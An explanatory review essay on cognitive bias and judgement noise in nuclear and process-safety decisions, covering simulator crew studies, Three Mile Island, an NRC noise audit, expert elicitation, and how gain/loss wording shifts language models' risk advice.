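Only crew 5 worked out for itself that both generators might be leaking. Its members spoke early on of a ruptured "generator or generators", asked for information about generator 2 and made sure they got it. Crews 1 and 2 sent a field operator, who works out in the plant, to take samples, but never followed up. Crew 3 learned of the second leak only because the experimenters, who played the field operator, decided to call back. In crew 4, two members repeatedly suggested testing generator 2, but the supervisor believed otherwise and the crew dropped the idea. Some crews changed their minds about which generator was leaking but still assumed that only one was.

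The crews may have been reasonable to believe there was only one leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a second leak are 1 to 20. If shine produces a high reading at generator 2 in 90% of cases without a leak, and a leak always produces one, a high reading only raises the odds to 1 to 18. A sample from the generator is a better test. If it is positive in 95% of cases with a leak and 5% without, a positive result raises the odds to about even. The crews' mistake was to rely on a reading that was likely under either diagnosis when they could have had the sample.

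The second scenario had leaks that the crew could not isolate. The procedures did not require anyone to find them, but the trainer thought it best to look. The table shows what the crews did and how they scored.

| Crew | Recognised both leaks in scenario 1? | Average score, scenario 1 | Looked for the leaks in scenario 2? | Scores for finding the two leaks | Score for cooling the reactor | Average score, scenario 2 |
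| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | 3.8 | A little | 3 and 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | No | 3.7 | Yes | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | After the call | 3.8 | No | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | No | 2.7 | No | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Yes | 4.7 | Yes | 2 and 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Two of the three scores in the second scenario reward finding the leaks, so crews that didn't look beyond the procedures were bound to score worse than those that did. On the third score, for cooling the reactor, crew 3 never looked and did as well as crew 2, which searched hard. Crew 5 also searched hard and did worst. But searching did not noticeably slow the crews down, so those that skipped it seem to have gained little.

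The evidence for misapplied expertise is weak. Andersen and his colleagues suggest that ignoring the leaks might have been the best strategy at the crews' home plants, but they had no recordings from those plants for comparison. A crew that simply followed its procedures would have behaved the same way.

The evidence that procedures discourage diagnosis is stronger. In the first scenario, every crew tried to get samples early on, and all but one gave up after entering the emergency procedures. But workload was rising at the same time, and no crew worked without procedures for comparison. The re-analysis covered five crews and was done by one person who knew how each had fared. It can show that licensed operators sometimes behave in these ways, but not how often they do or that a bias was the cause. The researchers call the findings exploratory.

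*Cognitive heuristics and biases in process control and maintenance work* (2019), from the Finnish research centre VTT, reviewed the literature on nuclear incidents and analysed problems from a simulator study at a Finnish plant. It identified only a small set of misjudgements in which biases "may have manifested themselves".

### When the crew agrees too soon

Crew 4's supervisor stopped a line of inquiry that two colleagues wanted to pursue. Nuclear operators regard leadership as one of the main sources of groupthink. In *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink*, Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen (2024) asked 22 licensed operators to tick the important items on a list of the causes, symptoms and remedies in Janis's theory. The causes they ticked most often were a leader who takes sides, a lack of methodical working habits and stress from outside threats. A close-knit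 group, which is central to Janis's definition, was not among the most-ticked causes.

The researchers also interviewed two crews of five. One operator worried that blind trust in the leader's position makes it hard to voice a conflicting view. Others said that stating something too confidently as fact can stop a team from considering alternatives. They suggested the leader should speak last or not at all. One crew thought an indecisive leader might be worse than a strong one, because nobody would push the crew to act. The questionnaire did not let operators add their own causes, so the answers show how they ranked Janis's ideas but not whether he left anything out.

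Kaarstad and two of the same colleagues had earlier tested one possible remedy. Many crews include a shift technical advisor, whose job is to give the supervisor independent advice. Five crews each worked through six scenarios with the advisor beside the supervisor, at a separate desk or in another room. Observers saw groupthink in all three arrangements, though less often with the advisor in another room, and they judged that advisors did their job best from there. But the crews performed no better. Kaarstad and colleagues were not surprised, because each lapse affected only one of several events in a scenario. With only five crews, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

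### After a bad outcome

A crew can also err by changing its behaviour too much after something goes wrong. This can look like ignorance to an observer. An operator who stops a train unnecessarily because of water on the track may be overreacting to yesterday's accident, or may not know how deep the water is.

In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart with a game about subway flooding. The 51 players, none recruited as professional dispatchers, saw the water level at two stations. They had 20 seconds to predict the level on the track between the stations, where there was no sensor, and to allow or refuse a train. Players lost 10 points for refusing a train and 50 if a train was trapped, which also ended the episode. Each person played ten episodes of up to ten rounds,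 and saw the true water level after every decision.

The researchers ran a computer model of memory through the same floods. It stores each round as a situation, a choice and a score. In a new round it recalls earlier ones, favouring those that are recent, frequent or similar, and gives each option the value

V = Σ pᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is a remembered score and pᵢ is the probability of recalling it. Suppose that trapped trains make up 0.3 of the recalled weight and that safe passages, which make up the rest, are worth nothing. Allowing the train is then worth 0.3 × (−50) = −15. Refusing it is worth −10, so the model refuses. The model cannot see the track either, so it should share any error that comes from missing information. An error that only the people make needs another explanation.

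People's predictions improved until episode 6, when their average error was 21.6%, close to the model's. In episode 7, the number of trapped trains jumped from about 30 to about 45, and people's error rose to 26.7%, mostly because they overestimated the water. The model's error kept falling. The gap between people's error and the model's was 3.9 percentage points in episode 7 and 4.4 in episode 8, both statistically significant. In episode 8, people and the model made the same decision only 47% of the time, down from a peak of 63%.

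Lou and colleagues conclude that the shock of trapped trains made people overcautious. The timing in episode 7 doesn't fit this explanation well. A trapped train ended the episode at once, so players made all their predictions in that episode before they could react to a trap in it. Traps in earlier episodes might have had an effect, but the results from episode 8 are better evidence.

The players may also have learned little by then. Even in their best episode, they chose the option with the higher expected score only 49% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin between the two options. Comparing people with a memory model is a promising way to identify overcorrection, but it still needs a trial with professional dispatchers. A gap between people and the model could also come from tiredness or a flaw in the model.

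### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of a crew's bias from those of its control room's design. The official record is the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979).

Early on 28 March 1979, an equipment fault raised the pressure in the plant's second reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but failed to close when the pressure fell. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

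A light in the control room led the crew to believe that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The design was misleading because operators who took the light to show the valve's position would be wrong whenever the valve failed to close.

The crew also believed the reactor system held too much water. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were pushing in 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned to keep the pressurizer at a specified level and feared the system was filling up completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But with a valve open at the top, the level in the pressurizer can rise while the system as a whole loses water, because steam forming elsewhere pushes water up into the pressurizer. The fuel overheated and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped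 damage if the crew had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

Other evidence could have corrected both beliefs. The pressure and temperature readings together meant that the cooling water was turning to steam, but no instrument combined them, so an operator had to make the connection. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Even on an ordinary day the crew could learn little from the alarms, because at least 52 were always lit, according to a shift supervisor's testimony. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

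The commission found that the operators "did not heed other indications" that the valve was open. Confirmation bias could explain this, and so could having a clear but false signal about the valve and too many alarms to sort through. The official record doesn't show how much each contributed.

Training and procedures made the mistake more likely. The training simulator could not reproduce these conditions, and the emergency procedure for a stuck valve omitted the fact that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. Supervisors and engineers who arrived later also struggled to understand what was happening. The commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. But it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause, and blamed the plant's owner, its suppliers and the regulator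 for the conditions in which the operators made their mistakes.

### Are the labels hindsight?

Researchers in naturalistic decision making study how experienced people make decisions on the job. The best known of them, the psychologist Gary Klein, stresses how well experts recognise patterns. On this view, settling quickly on a diagnosis is usually a skill, and people who look for biases after an accident see only the cases in which it failed.

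Research on nuclear crews gives this view some support. In *Control Room Operators' Cognitive Strategies in Complex Troubleshooting*, Laarni, Liinasuo and colleagues (2021) observed two crews handling five simulated incidents in a virtual-reality control room. The crews found all but one of the faults, and the operators could say what they thought the cause was and how they would test it.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman approached expertise from opposite directions but agreed that it can be trusted only when the environment contains regular patterns and people have the chance to learn them. Andersen and colleagues argue that a nuclear control room meets both conditions, because operators can see the consistent results of their actions. That is true of normal running and of emergencies that crews practise often, but much less true of rare combinations of faults like the one at Three Mile Island.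 The objection is therefore weakest for the events that matter most for a severe accident.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know how it turned out. Outcome bias, a related error, is judging a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew at the time. Murata (2022), in *Implications for Risk Taking Behavior Leading to Crashes or Disasters*, describes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that this kind of hindsight keeps organisations repeating similar accidents.

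An earlier paper by Murata and Nakamura, *Basic Study on Prevention of Human Error*, shows how easily bias labels can be applied after an event. Murata and Nakamura explain Three Mile Island by confirmation bias, the availability heuristic, framing and several forms of overconfidence. They say the main cause was that workers had left backup feedwater valves closed after maintenance, whereas the commission stressed the stuck relief valve and the reduced cooling. They also give the label confirmation bias to the belief that a known valve fault would not happen at this plant, though that belief involves no search for evidence. If the crew had distrusted the light and wasted time on a valve that had closed, an analyst could have found a bias to explain that too.

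The theory of groupthink has the same weakness. Janis built it on four American policy failures, including Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs, and he chose them because they had failed, so we can't learn from them how often close-knit groups agree quickly and turn out to be right.

Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the standard of good judgement before they know the result and by also studying cases that end well. The simulator studies partly do this, since their designers knew which parts had failed and every crew faced the same faults. The subway game does it more fully, because the model provides a standard for every round, including the successful ones.

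A stronger test would randomly assign crews to see the same evidence in different orders. Half would first see signs of a leak in generator 2, and half in generator 3. Once both groups had the same information, their diagnoses should agree on average. If each group still favoured the generator whose signs it saw first, this would show fixation without anyone judging a crew by its outcome.

Accident records occasionally include warnings written before the accident. In September 1977, the type of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island did so at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo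 that the same event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core and damage the fuel. He wrote the memo 13 months before Three Mile Island, so hindsight about that accident cannot explain his warning. He had seen one crew misread a rising level, and without needing to identify a bias, he asked the company to give operators clear instructions before another crew did the same.

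## Disagreement among experts who rate the same risk

Risk assessors have more time than a control-room crew, but two of them can still reach different answers about the same case. Daniel Kahneman became interested in this problem when he saw how differently an insurance company's underwriters judged identical cases. According to Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, executives expected the judgements to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. Such noise is easy to miss because it appears only when several people judge the same case and someone compares their answers.

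### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Suppose three assessors rate three defects from 0 (harmless) to 10 (an immediate danger), without seeing each other's ratings. The numbers are invented.

| Assessor | Leaking valve | Worn cable | Cracked weld | Assessor's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Average for the defect | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

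Assessor A is the most lenient on average and C the most severe. This difference between the assessors' averages is called level noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the standard deviation of the averages, which is 0.82 for averages of 4, 5 and 6.

The assessors also disagree in ways that their averages don't explain. A usually rates a point below the group, so we would expect A to give the cable a 4, but A gives it a 5, perhaps because A once dealt with a cable fire. B usually rates in line with the group, so we would expect a 5, but B gives it a 4. Pattern noise is the disagreement that remains after we allow for how severe each assessor is and how serious the group thinks each defect is. Its standard deviation in this table also happens to be 0.82.

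Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgement of the same case at different times, for example because of tiredness. If B rated the cable again after sleeping badly and gave it a 6, the two-point change would be occasion noise. Researchers can't separate occasion noise from the rest of the pattern noise with only one rating in each cell. They need the same people to rate the same case twice.

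Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the equations that connect these quantities, from a 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein:

- system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²
- mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

In the table, system noise² is 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.33. If the correct ratings were 5, 7 and 9, the group would be 2 points too low on every defect, so bias² would be 4 and the mean squared error would be 5.33.

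Averaging reduces only one of these terms. If a company averages the ratings of n independent assessors from a large pool with the same spread, the expected squared error is 4 + 1.33/n. Four assessors reduce it from 5.33 to 4.33, and a hundred reduce it to 4.01. It can't fall below 4, because the assessors all underrate the defects by the same amount on average. To keep their ratings independent, the assessors have to record them before discussing the case.

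Averaging can work well when some people guess too high and others too low. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the median of some 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was within a few pounds of the truth. Assessors who estimate the frequency of a rare accident often share the same sparse data and the same model, so they are more likely to err in the same direction.

Wahid and colleagues note that a psychological bias can show up as statistical bias if everyone shares it, or as noise if they don't. For example, if every office in a company used the same wording for the oil-leak question, any framing effect would be a shared bias. If half the offices used loss wording and half used gain wording, some of the effect would appear as disagreement between offices.

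### An audit of nuclear regulators

The NRC's regional offices work independently but follow the same procedures. In 2013 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the NRC find out why the offices differed in how they identified and resolved problems at plants, and the NRC agreed.

*An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* tested individual officials on two decisions. After an event at a plant, an official chooses how strongly to investigate. The options, from weakest to strongest, are no additional inspection, a special inspection team, an augmented inspection team and a full incident investigation. When inspectors find a deficiency, officials rate its safety significance as Green, White, Yellow or Red, with Red the most serious.

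Thirteen officials took part in the significance study, and ten of them also took part in the inspection study. Most were senior managers, and they averaged about 14 years of experience with the decision. Each study had its own five scenarios, based on real events but set at plants with made-up names. Officials worked alone and received the information they would normally get, in the usual format. The calculated probability or frequency of core damage was about one in a million in the medium-risk scenarios, close to the border between two responses, and above one in ten thousand in the high-risk scenarios.

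| Scenario | Inspection chosen | Significance rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk, obvious | Everyone agreed | 58% Green, 42% White |
| Low risk, less obvious | Everyone agreed | 50% Green, 50% White |
| Medium risk | 56% no additional inspection, 44% special | 59% Green, 33% White, 8% Yellow |
| High risk, obvious | 78% augmented, 22% special | Some Red |
| High risk, less obvious | 11% augmented, 89% special | No Red |

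An expert then judged 95.6% of the inspection choices to be proportionate to the risk, but only 63.7% of the significance ratings. The expert considered 20.7% of the ratings too high and 15.5% too low. The low-risk results are the most surprising, because those cases should have been easy. When a group splits evenly between Green and White, two officials picked at random will disagree at least half the time.

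The researchers observed that officials overreacted in low-risk cases and underreacted in high-risk ones. A preference for the middle of the scale could explain this, but so could noise alone, because officials can only misjudge a Green case by rating it too high and a Red case by rating it too low.

Some of the noise may have come from officials' habits and memories, judging by their written reasons. Some officials said they start with the weaker inspection and escalate if they find something, while others start with the stronger one to be safe. Such habits would produce level noise. One official recalled a similar case that had ended as a Red finding and chose the stronger inspection, which the expert also thought was right. Memories of particular cases differ from person to person, so they would tend to produce pattern noise. The study did not calculate level noise and pattern noise separately.

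### When the danger is less obvious

In the two high-risk inspection scenarios, 78% of officials chose the augmented team when the risk was obvious and 11% did when it was less obvious. These percentages fit seven and one out of nine answers. If the same nine people answered both, at least six of them chose a weaker inspection for the less obvious risk.

This resembles a framing effect, because the calculated risk was in the high range both times and officials responded less when it was harder to see. But the researchers also changed the facts, by varying how clearly the calculated risk fell into one response category and by adding complications that the calculation leaves out, such as a fault that might affect equipment beyond the system where it occurred. Officials may have been right to consider these complications, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 78% to 11% was due to framing.

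The expert who set the standard also seems to have treated the two scenarios differently. The two special inspections in the obvious scenario were the only inspection choices judged too weak, while the eight in the less obvious scenario counted as proportionate. Both answers to the medium-risk case, on which officials were almost evenly split, also counted as proportionate. The 95.6% figure therefore does not mean that the officials nearly always agreed with each other.

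### How much the audit can show

An official's confidence was a poor guide to whether their answer was proportionate. In the obvious high-risk inspection scenario, officials who gave proportionate answers were only 3.7% more confident than the others, and the difference was about 8% for significance ratings. Some officials were highly confident about every case, however ambiguous. Confidence appeared to fall with experience, but the researchers did not test this or the other differences statistically because the samples were small.

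Relying on one expert is another weakness because that person's judgement may also be noisy. Kejriwal and colleagues found similar noise in the human-written answer keys used to test AI models' common-sense reasoning. It shifted ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4%, and human performance by almost 10% in some cases. In the nuclear audit, the calculated risk values limited the expert's discretion, but a second expert might still have set some boundaries differently.

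The officials also had to decide in one sitting, without requesting more analysis or missing information from the plant's owner. Four people vote on a real significance rating, and several others influence it. The audit therefore measured how much people might disagree before they meet, and the final decisions may be more consistent. The NRC funded the study, and someone who worked there at the time proposed it and wrote the scenarios. That might make us warier of its favourable conclusion about the oversight programme as a whole than of its unflattering results on significance ratings.

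Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) describes a proposal to move an earlier screening step, which decides whether a problem is more than minor, into the significance process. The staff hope this will reduce subjectivity and improve consistency. The audit provides no evidence on whether it would, because in all its significance scenarios the problem had already passed the screening.

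### Does talking it over remove the noise?

*Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (Ewen, Canessa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion settles these differences. It studied seven wildlife-health experts planning to release the Guam kingfisher, a bird extinct in the wild, on a Pacific atoll. The experts made 20 sets of estimates, such as the chance that a bird would arrive infected with West Nile virus. They first worked separately, then saw each other's anonymous estimates, discussed them with a facilitator and could revise their own.

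For each pair of experts, the researchers divided the difference between two estimates by their average:

disagreement = |e₁ − e₂| / ((e₁ + e₂)/2)

Disagreement here is the difference between two estimates divided by their average, so estimates of 10% and 30% disagree by 100%. The maximum is 200%. Averaged over all pairs, final disagreement ranged from 94% to 151%, depending on the disease. At 94%, the higher estimate is almost three times the lower, and at 151% it is about seven times the lower.

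After the discussion, disagreement increased for nine of the 20 estimates, decreased for seven and stayed the same for four. Disagreement about the number of birds that West Nile virus would kill rose from 69% to 120%. Ewen and colleagues think the experts had different ideas of how disease would spread, which discussion exposed but did not resolve. The experts had no formal training in giving such estimates, and a panel of nuclear officials with a common rulebook might converge more. But the result is a reason not to assume that the NRC's meetings remove the disagreement found in the audit.

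### Biases in the numbers behind a PRA

When experts supply probabilities for a probabilistic risk assessment, some of their biases are easy to correct. For example, if they ignore how often an event normally happens, an analyst can ask for that frequency separately and combine the numbers. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) focus more on biases that persist after training and logical explanation. These include anchoring, overconfidence and giving too much probability to events that come easily to mind.

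Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which makes the uncertainty in a PRA look smaller than it is. How the analyst asks for an estimate affects how overconfident the expert is. The analyst can give a probability and ask for a value, such as the pump failure rate that has a 75% chance of being above the true rate, or give a value and ask for a probability, such as the chance that the true rate is above one in 1,000. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two experiments in which the second method produced less overconfidence.

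The layout of a fault tree can also change the estimates. Experts tend to spread probability evenly over the branches at first and then adjust too little. Suppose a pump can fail for electrical, mechanical or control reasons. An expert who starts with equal shares gives electrical faults one third. If the analyst splits that branch into "loss of power" and "faulty wiring", the tree has four branches and electrical faults start with one half. The pump is the same, so an expert who does not fully correct for the split violates description invariance, as does an assessor who responds to gain or loss wording.

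Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also discuss motivational biases, which come from wanting or fearing a particular result. They consider all of these biases hard to correct. Some are well meant, as when an expert raises an estimate to be safe. But if a model multiplies four probabilities together, and a different expert has doubled each one, the result is 16 times too high.

### Biases in hazard-study teams

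Chemical companies often identify hazards in team meetings. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a facilitator leads the team through the plant section by section, asking what could happen if, say, the flow in a pipe were too high or reversed.

In *Psychology of Decision Making in PHA*, a talk on process hazard analysis, Baybutt (2015) warns that the facilitator's first suggestion can anchor the team, and advises facilitators to hold back their views until the team has spoken. Members may also dismiss a combination of failures because they can't think of an example. The work is long and repetitive, so they may settle for the first adequate answer. These are plausible applications of general psychology, but Baybutt gives no measurements of how often these biases occur.

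In *Influencing the Human and Organisational Factors in Process Safety Risk Assessments*, Groot (2019) looked for biases in actual assessments at one chemical company. He found signs that experts assumed everyone else knew what they knew, which can close off discussion of new scenarios. Teams also seemed to replace hard questions with easier ones. He inferred this from gaps in their logic, such as a safety measure that made the accident neither less likely nor less severe. The review covered a limited number of reports and gives no counts, so it can't show how common these problems are.

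Groot also found that people avoided the highest and lowest ratings for how often a hazard would arise. The company's scale had only three levels, so anyone who avoided both ends had to choose the middle one. If everyone did this, a noise audit would show perfect agreement, even though frequent and rare hazards would get the same rating.

### Variation worth keeping

A regulator that tried to eliminate all variation would also lose some useful judgement. Suppose the same type of emergency generator fails at two identical plants, with the same calculated risk. If one failure comes from a design used at 20 reactors and the other from a design found nowhere else, the first deserves a stronger response. The researchers who audited the NRC use an example like this to explain why officials need some freedom to depart from the calculated risk.

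They also describe an official who had a hunch about a plant, chose a different inspection from the one recommended for the calculated risk, and discovered critical information. Such stories show that intuition sometimes works, but people are less likely to tell them when following a hunch uncovers nothing. A regulator could learn more by recording every departure from the recommended response and the reason for it, then checking what inspectors found.

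Differences between experts can also carry information. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a procedure that preserves these differences, taken from a major study of nuclear plant risk. Experts discuss the issue, study it separately and meet again to compare methods but not numbers. An analyst then asks each one for a probability distribution. The experts discuss their disagreements and may revise their answers, and the analyst averages the distributions without requiring consensus. If one expert thinks a pipe breaks between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and another between once in 100,000 and once in a million, the average covers both ranges. A forced compromise might fall between the two ranges, where neither expert thinks the true rate lies.

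Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is a problem mainly when an organisation wants to speak with one voice. A nuclear regulator wants that when it issues a rating, because a plant's rating should not depend on which officials handled its file. The regulator can still benefit from disagreement before it issues the rating, because one official may have noticed something the others missed.

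## How wording changes the risk advice of AI models

Two inspectors who ask the same AI model about the same leaking valve can get different advice if they describe the valve differently. Using the same model may therefore remove less of the noise between their judgments than we might expect.

A large language model generates its answer one piece at a time, calculating each piece from all the text before it, starting with the prompt (the user's question and any accompanying instructions or documents). Suppose one inspector writes that a valve has a 90% chance of lasting until the next shutdown, and another writes that it has a 10% chance of failing before then. The facts are the same, but the model calculates its answer from different words, so its advice may differ.

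*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a prompt can steer a model while the case stays the same. The prompt can favour one kind of judgement, make some evidence more prominent, or change the kind of task the model carries out. An inspector who types "confirm that this valve is safe to run" may be doing all three.

### The same probability, different advice

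In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user states the probability outright. They wrote 240 situations in which someone is considering a serious step, 60 each from healthcare, finance, law, and education and careers. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup.

Each situation came with four chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts. For the startup, the gain wording might give a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss wording would then give a 40% chance that it will not. The third wording was meant to be neutral but also mentioned the positive outcome, so the main comparison is between gain and loss. Seven models answered each prompt separately, giving a "yes", "no" or "uncertain"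 and a risk score from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of comparisons. In 92% of the changes, the recommendation was one step more cautious under loss wording. It went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 comparisons and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681.

Even one step can matter, because an engineer who asks whether to keep a pump running might order an inspection after "uncertain" but not after "yes". Readers could also notice the difference in tone. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and found that the answers to loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

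A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, which is a form of occasion noise. Zhang and colleagues measured this with three of the models and 32 of the situations, rewritten in a more conversational style. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to the two wordings, so randomness explains only a small part of the disagreement between wordings.

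| Model | Recommendation changed | "Yes" and "no" reversed | Average rise in risk score under loss wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

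GPT-4o-mini raises the average, but the other six models still average about 27%. The ranking of the models is not very stable. In the conversational test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, the reverse of their order in the table. That test used fewer situations, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a company choosing a model for risk advice would learn more from testing models on its own prompts than from a table like this.

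### Smaller effects when success is likely

Loss wording raised the risk score more when a good outcome was less likely. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%.

One possible explanation is that the models respond to the size of the number as well as the words around it. Loss wording states an 80% chance of failure when the chance of success is 20%, but only a 20% chance of failure when the chance of success is 80%. The models' scores for their own confidence partly fit this explanation. Under loss wording, they were 0.79 points more confident at a 20% chance of success and 0.14 points less confident at 80%. But at 60% they were still slightly more confident under loss wording, even though it contained the smaller number, so the words seem to matter too. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

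This pattern makes the results hard to apply to engineering, because the experiment tested only four points between 20% and 80%. A pump that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 99.9% chance of working. If the trend continued that far, wording would hardly affect the pump's risk score. But "0.1%" and "99.9%" look much less alike than "40%" and "60%", and a model might react to that difference.

### Probability canonicalization

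Probability canonicalization means rewriting every probability into one fixed form before the model answers. For the leaking valve, it would work like this:

1. Find the statement of probability in the prompt, here a 10% chance that the valve fails before the next shutdown.
2. Identify the complementary outcome, which is that the valve lasts until the shutdown.
3. Calculate the missing probability: 100% − 10% = 90%.
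4. Replace the original statement with a standard sentence that gives both, always in the same order: "The probability that the valve will last until the next shutdown is 90%; the probability that it will not is 10%."
5. Send the rewritten prompt to the model, with everything else unchanged.

On the 32 conversational situations, this cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7% and the average difference in risk score from 0.36 to −0.01. Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the probability unchanged and telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing. That helped less, and 22.8% of recommendations still changed.

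Canonicalization works because it rewrites the gain and loss versions of a prompt into the same text. The model's answers to the two versions can then differ only as often as its answers to any repeated prompt, and the 6.7% rate after rewriting is close to the 7.1% found for repeats. The model is still just as sensitive to wording, but it no longer receives two wordings. The method should therefore work on any model, which makes it attractive in practice.

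The method has nothing to rewrite when an assessor gives no numerical probability, either because they write that a failure is "unlikely" or because they ask the model to estimate the probability. An outcome also doesn't always have one obvious complement. A valve, for example, might hold, drip or burst. The researchers filled in the probabilities themselves in the experiment, so they didn't measure how often a program would misread a real prompt at the first step.

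The experiment also did not show that canonicalization makes the advice better, because most of the situations had no correct answer to compare it with. The standard sentence used in canonicalization puts the good outcome first, which could make every answer a little too bold.

### Sure losses and gambles

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had six models choose between a sure option and a gamble, a task closer to the disease problem. The models made 11,519 choices about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm threatening municipal equipment and a wildfire. The sure option always kept a third of what was at stake, and the gamble kept everything or nothing. Each topic appeared in both gain and loss wording.

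Before choosing, a model could read either no information cards or up to two, three or four of the seven available, which had titles such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Worst case". The table shows how many percentage points more often each model took the sure option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
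| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model had a larger gap than the 22 points that Kühberger reports for people across more than 40 studies. With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of 18 cases. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided before most of the runs that a gap under 10 points would matter little. Only two of the 18 gaps with cards were clearly below 10 points, ten were at or above it, and the other six were too uncertain to classify.

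The storm is the closest of the four topics to critical infrastructure. With cards available, Llama 4 Maverick chose the sure option 98% of the time when the prompt described equipment as saved and 51% of the time when it described equipment as lost. GPT-4.1 chose it 100% and 99% of the time, respectively.

The experiment can't show that more information makes a model less sensitive to wording, because most of the details on the cards, such as delays, side effects and cascading outages, counted against the gamble. Such details would reduce gambling under loss wording, where the models tended to gamble, but hardly at all under gain wording, where they already took the sure option nearly every time. The gap between the two would therefore narrow even if wording affected the models as much as ever.

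Adding cards also changed the format, since the model had to pick which cards to read before answering instead of answering at once. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem, and in that comparison the gap shrank in four models and grew in two. The cards also described the outcomes in both ways, with "Benefits" giving what the option keeps and "Worst case" what it loses. A model that opened both had read something like a canonicalized prompt, which might explain part of the improvement.

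Even with cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still had a gap, and most of it came from one scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. The famous disease problem may have been in their training text, or the mention of deaths may have affected their answers. When the researchers paraphrased the scenarios, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A test that uses a single wording of a single problem could therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is.

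### Do reasoning models avoid the problem?

All six models were fairly old and answered without reasoning through intermediate steps first. Chandramouli and Gernand turned off the "thinking" step in Gemini 2.5 Flash and left out reasoning models because *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) had found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models choices between gambles with stated amounts and probabilities, such as a 70% chance of $100. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, regardless of the order of the options. Models that answer directly were much more sensitive to order and wording. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference.

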